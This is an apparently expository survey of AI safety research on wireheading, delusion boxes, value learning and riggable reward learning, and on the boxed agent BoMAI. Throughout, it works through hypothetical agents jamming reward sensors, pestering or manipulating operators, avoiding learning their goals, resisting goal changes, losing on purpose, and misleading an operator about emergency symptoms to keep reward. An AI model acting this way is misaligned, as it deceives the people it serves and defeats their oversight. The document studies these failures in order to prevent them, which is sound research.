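Yampolskiy's main objection to the consensus was that perfect prediction is impossible. He argued that a machine that judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, while making trillions of decisions per second, would go astray as soon as it was turned on. This overstates the risk, because few of a machine's decisions are about changing its goal, and it can refuse any change it doesn't understand. Tětek and colleagues' later result, that small errors of choice can compound until a self-modifying agent has lost everything, supports the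 same worry better.

He also suggested that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose is to achieve goals in general, and switch to easier ones. That would follow for Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have then, but not for an agent that uses its current utility function.

Curt Welch, replying to Tyler in the 2011 newsgroup thread, thought this distinction would disappear in hardware. Any machine that maximizes utility must have one part that calculates utility and another that chooses actions. Welch argued that the second part is related to the first as a reward learner is to its source of reward, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that it could tamper with the first part. Tyler partly agreed. He thought such systems would probably wirehead unless their designers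 took special care, but that putting the calculation inside the agent at least let the designers build in the goal.

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* gives the answer that later writers have generally relied on. An observation-utility agent applies its current utility calculator to each plan instead of predicting what the calculator will output later, so it scores a plan to corrupt the calculator by the plan's real consequences. Demski called the incentive to hack the source of reward the "easy problem of wireheading" and presented observation-utility agents as a way around it.

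This answers Welch's objection if the agent really chooses in this way, but it covers only interference with the calculator. A delusion box changes the calculator's input and leaves the calculator itself intact, which is why the realistic agent whose utility was the gauge reading kept its goal and still jammed the gauge. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) therefore lists wireheading and delusion boxes as separate sources of misalignment and proposes a remedy for each.

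## Can an agent learn its utility function without manipulating what it learns?

Dewey's observation-utility maximizer scores its whole history with a fixed function, so its designers have to write that function in full before switching the agent on. Dewey thought this gave up the main attraction of reinforcement learning, which seems to let people apply an intelligent agent to a problem without first spelling out the goal. To recover that flexibility without returning to rewards, he proposed the value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and treats its history as evidence about which one is.

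### Dewey's formula

At step $k$ the value learner chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid h_{<k}\,a) \sum_{U} U(h)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

- $h$ is a possible complete history, and $P_1$ is the same as $P$ in the observation-utility maximizer's formula.
- $U$ runs over a pool of candidate utility functions that the designer supplies, and $U(h)$ is the score that a candidate gives to the history.
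- $P_2(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right candidate, given everything that happens in $h$.

The inner sum scores a possible future by averaging the candidates' scores, weighting each candidate by how credible it would be at the end of that future. The outer sum averages these scores over the possible futures.

The designer's choice of $P_2$ determines what counts as evidence about the goal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), contrasts such evidence with reward, using the example of an owner who often calls an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would want to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner would treat it as a clue to something else it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable.

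An agent unsure of its goal must weight each possible goal by the probability it would assign that goal at the end of the future being evaluated, not by its current probability. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent thinks it equally likely that its goal is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which goal is right. If it uses its current, even weights, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it is worth 1 on average, and the agent kills three people without asking. Dewey's formula gives each outcome full weight under the goal the agent would then believe in, so asking is worth 2 and the agent asks.

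This seems to conflict with the earlier result that an agent keeps its goal only if it judges the future by its current utility function. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, makes an observation that resolves the conflict. The inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on $h$, so it is itself a utility function:

$$W(h) = \sum_{U} U(h)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer whose fixed function is $W$. The learning rule is part of $W$, so the agent can learn without changing its goal. But for the same reason, it will exploit any flaw in the rule, as it would a flaw in any other utility function.

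### When the agent can't shift the odds

Dewey claimed in a footnote that there is no such flaw to exploit. As long as $P$ obeys the axioms of probability, he wrote, an agent "cannot purposefully increase or decrease the probability" of any utility function through its actions. The footnote doesn't include a derivation, but the identity behind it is short:

$$\sum_{h} P_1(h \mid a)\, P_2(U \mid h) = \sum_{h} P(U, h \mid a) = P(U \mid a) = P(U)$$

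The left-hand side is the probability the agent expects to assign to $U$ later if it takes action $a$, and the right-hand side is the probability it assigns to $U$ now.

The axioms guarantee that multiplying $P_1$ by $P_2$ gives a proper joint distribution for each action, but the probability of $U$ may differ between actions. It is the same for every action if these distributions all come from one joint distribution over histories and utility functions in which the right function doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent's actions then affect only the evidence it sees.

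Suppose the operator of the water valve wants either a flowing tap ("water") or a dry basement ("dry"), and the controller thinks these equally likely. Opening the valve is worth 10 under "water" and 0 under "dry". Closing it is worth 0 under "water" and 4 under "dry", because the basement leaks anyway. The controller can ask the operator, who presses a button for one of the goals and picks the right one nine times in ten. It can also pester the operator, who will then press "water" whichever goal is right.

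A controller whose beliefs fit the identity accounts for all this. If it asks politely, each button is equally likely. A "water" press raises the probability of "water" to 0.9, and a "dry" press lowers it to 0.1, so the average is still 0.5. If it pesters the operator, it is certain to see a "water" press, so the press gives it no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5.

Milder pressure doesn't help either. Suppose it makes all operators who want water press "water", along with 80% of those who want a dry basement. The controller then sees a "water" press 90% of the time and raises the probability that the goal is "water" to 5/9. The other 10% of the time, it sees a "dry" press and lowers that probability to 0. The average is 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 0, which is again 0.5.

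### When the agent picks its own goal

Now suppose the designer uses a simpler rule, where the goal is whichever button the operator presses. If nobody presses a button, the two goals keep equal weight. This rule doesn't break any axiom, because it gives every history a proper set of probabilities. But pestering now raises the expected probability of "water" from 0.5 to 1.

| Plan | Value to a controller that treats the press as evidence | Value to a controller that treats the press as the goal | What the operator really gets, on average |
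|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 6.3 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Pester the operator, then open the valve | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The first controller asks politely. The second pesters the operator because "water" is the easier goal, and it expects a score of 10 while the operator gets 5.

A more careful rule can fail too. Suppose $P_2$ correctly treats a press as 90% reliable, but the designer never thought of pestering. The controller learns from experience that pestering always produces a "water" press, and $P_2$ still gives that press a weight of 0.9, so pestering is worth 9 and asking 6.3. Jamming the gauge scored well in the same way when a designer wrote a fixed rule for reading it into the utility function.

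A third controller takes the goal to be whatever the operator wants at the end of the run. If it talks the operator into truly wanting water, its final belief about the goal is accurate, but it has chosen the goal itself. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a test that covers this case. A design has a problem if pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains would have positive expected utility for the AI.

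Commenters on *Superintelligence 21* disagreed about whether a value learner could avoid the problem. One argued that the owner's word makes something a positive example, so torturing the owner to get the word is a valid generalization of the training data. Another replied that this depends on the agent's model. If the agent takes the word to be a consequence of some underlying quality, forcing the owner to say it does not create the quality. Both commenters are right because the data fit either reading, so the designer has to build the second reading into $P_2$.

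### Learning that the agent would rather avoid

An agent can also manipulate what it learns by refusing to learn. In a second version of "Cake or Death", Armstrong supposed that the agent already knows the answer will be "cake", but keeps its even weights until it asks. Asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. This can't happen to an ordinary Bayesian reasoner learning a fact, because if it knows what it will believe after seeing some evidence, it already believes it. Armstrong proposed the same requirement for goals and called it "conservation of expected ethics": no action may change the expected probability of any utility function. Dewey's footnote had claimed that this condition holds, and Armstrong made it a design requirement.

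Armstrong then showed that the requirement is too weak. Suppose an agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. If it weights the two goals equally, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose that, if it asks, a reliable source will say that the harder thing is the right goal. It would then make one of the harder thing, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to ask. The probability of "cake" stays at 1/2 whether or not it asks, so the agent meets the requirement but still avoids learning the right goal.

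The stronger version of the requirement must hold conditional on any fact. For instance, given that cakes are easy to make, no action may change the expected probability that baking cakes is the right goal. An agent that satisfies this version already believes what the reliable source would say, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build such an agent, or whether the stronger version was too strict to be useful.

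So he also described an agent that is indifferent to having its goal changed. When an authorized signal switches its goal from $u$ to $v$, its utility becomes

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under the new goal, and the third adds what it would have expected had the signal failed. A controller that expects 10 from "water" and 4 from "dry" would expect 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 after a switch to "dry", so it has no reason to resist or encourage the switch. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a post on the same idea, recommends putting any positive desire to learn better values into a separate module that people can adjust.

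Before the switch, an indifferent agent cares only about $u$, so it would wreck the basement's drainage pump to get slightly more water, even if it knew that its goal would be "dry" tomorrow. Armstrong called this a feature of the setup but conceded that it may be undesirable. He also noted that the agent might not protect the machinery that updates its goal, and might build helpers without that machinery.

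### Bostrom's envelope

Bostrom gave value learning its best-known presentation in *Superintelligence*, where he called his version of Dewey's agent AI-VL. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives its estimate of the value of a possible world $w$ as

$$\hat U(w) = \sum_i U_i(w)\, P(\nu(U_i) \mid w)$$

Here $\nu(U_i)$ is the statement that $U_i$ meets the "value criterion", a fixed description of which utility function is the right one. In Bostrom's example, the criterion is to maximize the realization of the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent doesn't know what the envelope contains, but it can study the person who wrote the description, and what it learns changes its beliefs about its goal without changing the goal.

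Bostrom's formula attaches the probabilities to worlds, while Dewey's attaches them to histories. Armstrong, who also used worlds, criticized Dewey for not distinguishing worlds that the agent can't tell apart. This distinction can change the result. Suppose that two worlds are equally likely after some history. In one, the operator wants water and the tap is running. In the other, the operator wants a dry basement and has one. Averaging over worlds gives 1, because the operator is satisfied in both. Dewey's formula gives each goal an average score of 0.5, because each is met in only one world, then weights each score by 0.5, for a total of 0.5.

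Petersen saw a danger in "thinkful wishing", the converse of wishful thinking, in which an agent adjusts its goals to fit its picture of the world. An example is deciding that grapes out of reach weren't worth wanting. Petersen expected AI-VL to be under pressure to do this, because a plan looks better if the utility function comes to favor worlds that are easy to reach. This argument holds for the controller that pesters its operator, but not for an agent trying to find out what somebody has already written in an envelope, because no plan changes the writing.

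### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, 2020) turned these cases into a general theory. In its model, the agent interacts with its environment for a fixed number of steps, and a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function for every complete history. The reward functions score whole histories, so they correspond to Dewey's $U$, and the learning process corresponds to $P_2$.

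A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point on, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent plans to do. Otherwise it is *riggable*. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the agent learns about it only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the same reasoning as in the identity above.

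In the running example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1. What kind of learning process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Nothing, because either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
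| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Leaves the odds at one half, but can change the answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Picks the career | Riggable |

The middle case is influenceable because some of the possible worlds don't determine a goal. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent makes banking the right goal for certain if it asks her, and medicine if it asks him.

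An agent can still misuse an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

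The main theorem is that, over a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behavior. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough for the theorem to hold.

The theorem doesn't make that behavior good, since the chess agent's counterpart must also lose on purpose. The counterpart's goals are odd mixtures of rewards. In the child's middle case, if both parents would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who has heard only the mother say "banker" thinks these two worlds equally likely, and the two mixtures average to exactly the banker's reward. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from steering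 what it learns, but the designer still has to attach a sensible goal to each environment.

Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward by every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowered the child's reward by 1 point under either career. A child who knows both parents' answers would still ask her, because that leads to a total of 9, while asking the father leads to a total of 1. Yet by either reward function alone, asking the father is better by a point. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to give it less reward than an alternative by every candidate function. They also proved that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

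They demonstrated the effects in a small grid world, running Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, 1,000 times for each setup. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and every move carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each career half the weight. They compared this agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and they treated her answer as the truth.

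| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and evenly split | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
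| The same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the learner knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the answer counts, so it wastes four moves. In the second row, the learner knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids hearing the answer.

### What the condition costs

The second agent uses a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with another envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximize whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it is told to maximize the function the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can't influence its goal. It can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that about what the envelope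 would otherwise have contained.

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way, by fixing a default course of action and defining the goal as what the process would have taught the agent under that default. The choice of default matters a great deal. In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted and the father's did not. If the default is for the agent to be off, a complaint about its conduct counts only as evidence of what the person would have wanted, because nobody would have made the complaint under that default.

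*Value learners & wireheading* similarly suggests using a model of how the goal gets updated that leaves out the agent's own influence, and this model doesn't have to be accurate. The post concedes that this looks like "weird doublethink" but compares it to how people reason about moral information.

The condition also requires the designers to decide in advance how everything the agent might see bears on what people want. If they can revise the rule later, the agent has a reason to influence the revision. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Suppose the installer of the water valve crossed the wires of the two buttons, and $P_2$ treats each press as 90% reliable. An operator who wants water presses "water" three times, and the controller then assigns "dry" 729 times the probability of "water". More presses increase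 the ratio. The rule that prevents the controller from influencing its own goal also prevents the operator from correcting it, unless the designers planned for crossed wires.

Even the terms are hard to define. Armstrong and colleagues note that a rule based on asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that no proposal for value learning had yet satisfactorily defined human values, and that ordinary utility functions cannot represent values that change. For example, American law held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit, until airplanes made that unworkable and Congress and the Supreme Court narrowed the concept. A learner that took the old rule as a fixed preference could not predict that people would give it up.

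Evidence can't fully determine the utility function either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a value by how a person would judge an outcome on encountering it, so people can value things they have never thought about. Their past words and actions don't directly settle those cases, so the agent's answer depends on how $P_2$ generalizes. Evidence also can't add the right function to the pool if it isn't already there.

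Bostrom called the computation "wildly computationally intractable", and approximating it also causes trouble, as *Value learners & wireheading* points out. An agent that looks only ten steps ahead would prefer that its next self look nine steps ahead, and the one after that eight, so that they all plan for the same ten steps. It therefore has a reason to weaken its later planning. According to the post, an approximation that changes over time looks to the agent like unwanted drift in its values.

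Armstrong and colleagues suggested looking for a learning process that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change while it runs.

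## How did these results enter reinforcement learning?

Dewey's value learner can still gain by steering the evidence about its goal, and a reward maximizer gains by faking its reward. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter treated these as one problem. They wanted an agent that people could train with rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but that would have no reason to fake them.

### Reward as evidence

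Their model is a formal version of the delusion box that alters only the reward, and it covers one action and one reward. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, has a utility function $u^*$ that the agent doesn't know. The principal sends an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, and the agent receives $r = d_s(\check r)$. The self-delusion function $d_s$ is part of the state and has the same role as the program in Ring and Orseau's box. If the sensor works, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged.

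The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts events: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. $C$ concerns what the principal wants: $C(u)$ is the weight of a candidate utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total weight of the candidates that score state $s$ at $r$. Everitt and Hutter compared three ways to value an action:

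$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reward maximizer:}\quad & \sum_{s,r} r\; B(r \mid s)\,B(s \mid a)\\
\text{utility agent:}\quad & \sum_{s} u(s)\; B(s \mid a)\\
\text{value reinforcement learner:}\quad & \sum_{s,r} \Big[\sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s,r)\Big]\, B(r \mid s)\,B(s \mid a)
\end{aligned}$$

The reward maximizer jams its sensor, for the reasons already given. The utility agent, which follows Hibbard's idea, has no reason to touch the sensor because its formula doesn't contain the reward. But its designers must write $u$ in terms of the agent's internal description of the world, and they may be unable to read that description if it is a neural network's.

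The value reinforcement learner uses the reward $r$ to infer which utility function is right. It drops every candidate that gives the state a value other than $r$, then scores the state by the average of those that remain. This doesn't prevent wireheading by itself, because the average is then also $r$. Everitt and Hutter used this argument to prove that the learner values every action just as the reward maximizer does.

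### The consistency condition

Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. An action is *consistency preserving* if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

An action passes the test if the rewards the agent expects to observe match those it would expect from its beliefs about what the principal wants. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two match wherever the sensor works. Jamming the sensor normally fails the test, because the agent is then certain of observing a reward of 1 but uncertain whether the state deserves it. Among the actions that pass, the agent takes the one with the highest value under the third formula.

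Their main theorem is that the value of any such action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} \Big[\sum_u u(s)\, C(u)\Big]\, B(s \mid a)$$

The observed reward is gone from the formula. The agent scores states by its present beliefs about the right utility function, so it can't gain by making the evidence favor an easier one. The proof takes one line:

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, B(r \mid s) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u)\, \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

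The first step is Bayes' rule. The second uses the condition to cancel $B(r \mid s)$ against $C(r \mid s)$. The last holds because each candidate gives a state exactly one reward, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The result is a version of Armstrong's requirement that no action may change the expected probability of any utility function. Armstrong stated the requirement directly, whereas here it follows from comparing two probabilities that the agent can calculate. The agent still learns, because the reward it receives can change its beliefs. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, you learn nothing about whether there is milk in the fridge by deciding to look, but you do by seeing the milk. An agent that deludes itself is like someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

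Everitt and Hutter considered building an agent that maximizes the reduced formula without the restriction. Over many steps, the agent would have to update $C$ as rewards came in, so its later selves would maximize different functions. Because it would judge their choices by its present function, it would have a reason to stop itself from learning.

### Losing at chess on purpose

The paper illustrates the restriction with a chess-playing agent that gives a weight of 2/3 to the possibility that its principal wants it to win and 1/3 to the possibility that its principal wants it to lose. The agent can steer the game to a neutral position, which scores 0 under both possibilities, or it can lose, which scores −1 under "win" and 1 under "lose". It can also jam its reward sensor at 1.

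If the agent loses and jams the sensor, it is certain to see a 1. Only the "lose" candidate gives a lost game a 1, so the agent will conclude that it was supposed to lose. By the third formula, this plan is worth 1. The restriction rules the plan out because $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1 and $C(1 \mid s)$ is 1/3.

| Plan | Reward maximizer | Value learner, unrestricted | Passes the test? | Value learner, restricted |
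|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, sensor working | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor working | −1/3 | −1/3 | yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | 1 | no | – |
| Neutral position, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | undefined | no | – |

The restricted agent keeps the position neutral. The equivalence proof misses the case in the last row, where no candidate gives a neutral position a 1, so the learner's update divides by zero. The reward maximizer only has to jam the sensor, whatever the position, while the unrestricted learner also has to lose the game so that some candidate is consistent with the reward.

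Everitt and Hutter wrote that two other kinds of tampering pass the test in this example, a sensor that always shows 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their own definition, both pass only in the neutral position, where the true reward is 0. In a lost game, the first fails because the agent assigns probability 0 to seeing a 0, and the second fails because it would show a 1 with probability 2/3, while $C$ assigns 1/3. Their conclusion that the agent avoids losing still holds.

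The theorem gives the agent no incentive to swap the signals, but it doesn't forbid the swap. If the two candidates had equal weight, the swapped sensor would show a 1 half of the time, exactly as $C$ expects, and it would pass. An agent that lost a game with this sensor would then learn the opposite of what the principal wants. Here Everitt and Hutter also assume that an agent deludes itself only on purpose. They argue that tampering usually takes effort and means giving up other opportunities.

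### A test with twenty states

They also ran a small program with 20 states, each pairing one of five inner states with one of four sensors. One sensor works, one reverses the sign of the reward, one always shows −3 and one always shows 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3, there are ten candidate utility functions, and the agent chooses which state to go to.

The learner first had to work out $C$ from $B$. In a state where the sensor is known to work, the probability of each reward must equal the total weight of the candidates that assign that reward, which gives linear equations for the weights. In the chess example, one lost game with a working sensor is enough, because a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 means that "win" has a weight of 2/3. A neutral position would give no information about the weights. With seven rewards and ten candidates, two well-chosen states were enough.

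The reward maximizer always went to a state where the sensor shows 3. The learner recovered the weights to high precision and chose among the actions that passed the test. Under most settings, only states with a working sensor passed. The program confirms the algebra but gives little evidence about behavior in harder environments, because the agent makes one choice from a list of states it already understands. Everitt and Hutter give no figures for how much true utility it obtained.

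### What the condition takes for granted

The main attraction of the method is that the designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. But the agent has to know how its states relate to self-delusion. Both $B$ and $C$ start from the state $s$, which includes the condition of the sensor. If the agent's description of the world leaves out the sensor's condition, a lost game with a working sensor and one with a jammed sensor count as the same state, and the test gives the same result for both.

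The designers also need a few states in which they are sure the sensor works. If they calculated $C$ from a lost game whose sensor was secretly jammed at 1, all the weight would go to "lose". Losing with a jammed sensor would then pass the test and be worth 1.

The restriction also doesn't follow from the agent's objective, which still assigns a value of 1 to losing with a jammed sensor. Only the list of permitted actions prevents the agent from jamming it. An action that deleted the restriction but left the sensor alone would be permitted, because the sensor would still work in the resulting state. The theorem doesn't address this case because its model has a single step, so the agent has no later step in which to benefit. Everitt and Hutter dealt with self-modification separately, in the companion paper with Filan and others, and put the extension to many steps first on their list of open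 questions.

The test is also very strict because it must hold exactly for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. A one-in-a-million chance that the sensor breaks is enough to rule an action out, so the agent could end up with no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action always passes, and they leave open whether an approximate test would be enough.

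Finally, the pool of candidates may include a function that scores the reported reward itself, such as one that gives 1 to any state where the sensor shows 1. Every observed reward fits this function, so evidence can rule out other candidates but not this one. If it held all the weight, jamming the sensor would pass the test and receive the maximum score. The paper shows that the problem disappears if every candidate ignores the condition of the sensor, so the designers must choose the pool with care after all.

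### From delusion to corruption

A year later, Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, moved the problem into the standard reinforcement learning framework, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. The reward from the inner environment became the *true reward* of a state, and the box's program became a *corruption function* that turns the true reward into the observed one. For example, a cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward. Everitt and colleagues dropped the universal prior and the uncomputable agent, and their model can describe a weak learner or a buggy sensor as easily as a superintelligent agent. The agent can no longer write the program, however. It can walk into the shower, but the corruption there is fixed, and they left the case of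 an agent that builds a delusion box around itself to future work.

| | Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Everitt and Hutter, 2016 | Corrupted reward, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered reward | part of the inner environment's output | inner reward | true reward |
| Tampering | a program that the agent sends to the box | self-delusion function, part of the state | corruption function, fixed for each state |
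| Agent | universal agent | agent with beliefs $B$ and $C$ | any learner in a finite world |
| Measure of failure | using the box | an incentive to fake the reward | true reward lost compared with an informed agent |

Everitt and colleagues also used the new model to study an agent that treats reward as evidence but doesn't know which states are corrupt. They proved that a Bayesian agent which maximizes expected true reward can do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, of which at most two are, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. It settles in the state that looks best, although its observations fit equally well with a world where that state is the worst. Known honest states don't help, because almost any reward function is possible and the reward in an honest state is evidence only about that state. In the 2016 program, two honest states were enough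 because there were only ten candidate functions. The agent can learn the true rewards if it gets information about each state from a safe state, or from enough other states that the honest ones outnumber the corrupt ones.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later used causal diagrams to work out which agent designs remove the incentive to tamper (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They treated the delusion box as tampering with the reward function's input.

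### A universal agent in a sealed room

Other researchers kept the universal agent and its reward, and tried to make seizing the reward pointless. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes of a fixed number of steps and maximizes only the current episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the reward is 0 for every remaining step.

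Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest answers earn 0.8 per step. After 10 steps, BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and rig the reward system so that it always pays 1. BoMAI would then lose the 72 points it could still earn in the episode, and the rigged rewards would arrive only in later episodes, which it ignores when choosing its actions. A reward maximizer with a long horizon would recover those points after 360 steps of rigged rewards.

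Like AIXI, BoMAI gives a prior weight to every computable model of the world, but it acts on the single most probable one. It explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more, and it measures learning much as the 2013 knowledge seeker does. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post that invited criticism of the design, Cohen (2019) explained that an agent exploring out of its own curiosity "has to try killing everyone just to check". Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of exploring falls to zero and that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything.

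Sealing the room works only if BoMAI also believes that the room is sealed. BoMAI could model its reward as what the operator types, or as what a certain memory cell in the computer holds, and someone outside could alter that cell later. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make the same predictions, so experience never rules out the second. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world.

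Cohen and colleagues dealt with this through the prior. Each model can use only $\ell$ cells of working memory during an episode, with no limit between episodes. Its prior weight includes the factor $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events can affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking the room. If $\beta$ is 0.01, each extra cell divides the weight by 100.

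The main theorem about BoMAI concerns *benign* models, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on what the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some point on approaches 1. The proof groups together all models that need more memory than the true one. If the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the group's combined weight, the chance that members of the group keep returning to the highest weight is at most 1 in 1,000, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this chance smaller still. The remaining models are eventually accurate and use no more memory than the true one.

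The last step, that such models are benign, is an assumption, and the safety claim depends mostly on it. Cohen and colleagues call it the Space Requirements Assumption. They found some support for it in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, where the better programs on the public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This fits the idea that modeling more takes more memory, but it doesn't test the comparison the proof depends on, between accurate models of a room with and without the world around it. The proof also assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

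An earlier version of the design used a prior that penalized slow models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on Cohen's post that a model could avoid the penalty for an enormous number of episodes by working out its predictions in advance and storing them in a table. Cohen conceded the point, and the version published in 2020 uses the memory penalty instead. Christiano also thought safety in the limit was easier to get than it sounded, provided nothing went irreversibly wrong before then. The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen suspected it would be safe throughout its life, because it should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

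Wei Dai, whose 2002 message had warned that AIXI would find the weak points of whoever evaluated it, raised the same problem about BoMAI's operator. BoMAI has no reason to seize power outside the room, but it would manipulate the operator's mind to get full reward if it could. Cohen agreed that the design guarantees nothing about the operator. Dai also gave an example that involves no manipulation, in which an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI has a reason to answer no even when the true answer is yes, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for the hospital.

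## Do results about ideal agents apply to trained ones?

Cohen and colleagues defined BoMAI to maximize reward, and AIXI is defined to do the same. Developers make today's AI systems by training a neural network, usually on a huge amount of text first, and then using reward to adjust it until it scores well on many tasks. The finished network need not contain any instruction to maximize reward.

Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward maximizer will use a delusion box relies on four assumptions:

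- The agent has unlimited computing time, so it considers every computable world, including those with a box.
- It plans through every possible future within its horizon.
- It already thinks a box likely enough to be worth using.
- It maximizes reward by definition.

### Limited computing and limited planning

A real machine considers far fewer worlds than a universal agent and may leave out those with a box. It would then leave the box alone even if it maximized reward. But limits on computing also weaken the knowledge seeker's protection, because a limited agent can't always predict what its own programs will output. And developers can't count on a real machine getting steadily closer to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown that an ordinary program's guesses could eventually settle on AIXI's exact choices.

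An agent that plans only a short way ahead can also miss the box. The maze agent, for example, ignored the sensor tile until it was six steps away. Some learners don't plan at all. Orseau told MIRI that approximations of AIXI build a model of the environment and plan with it, whereas Q-learning only learns how much reward to expect from each action in each state.

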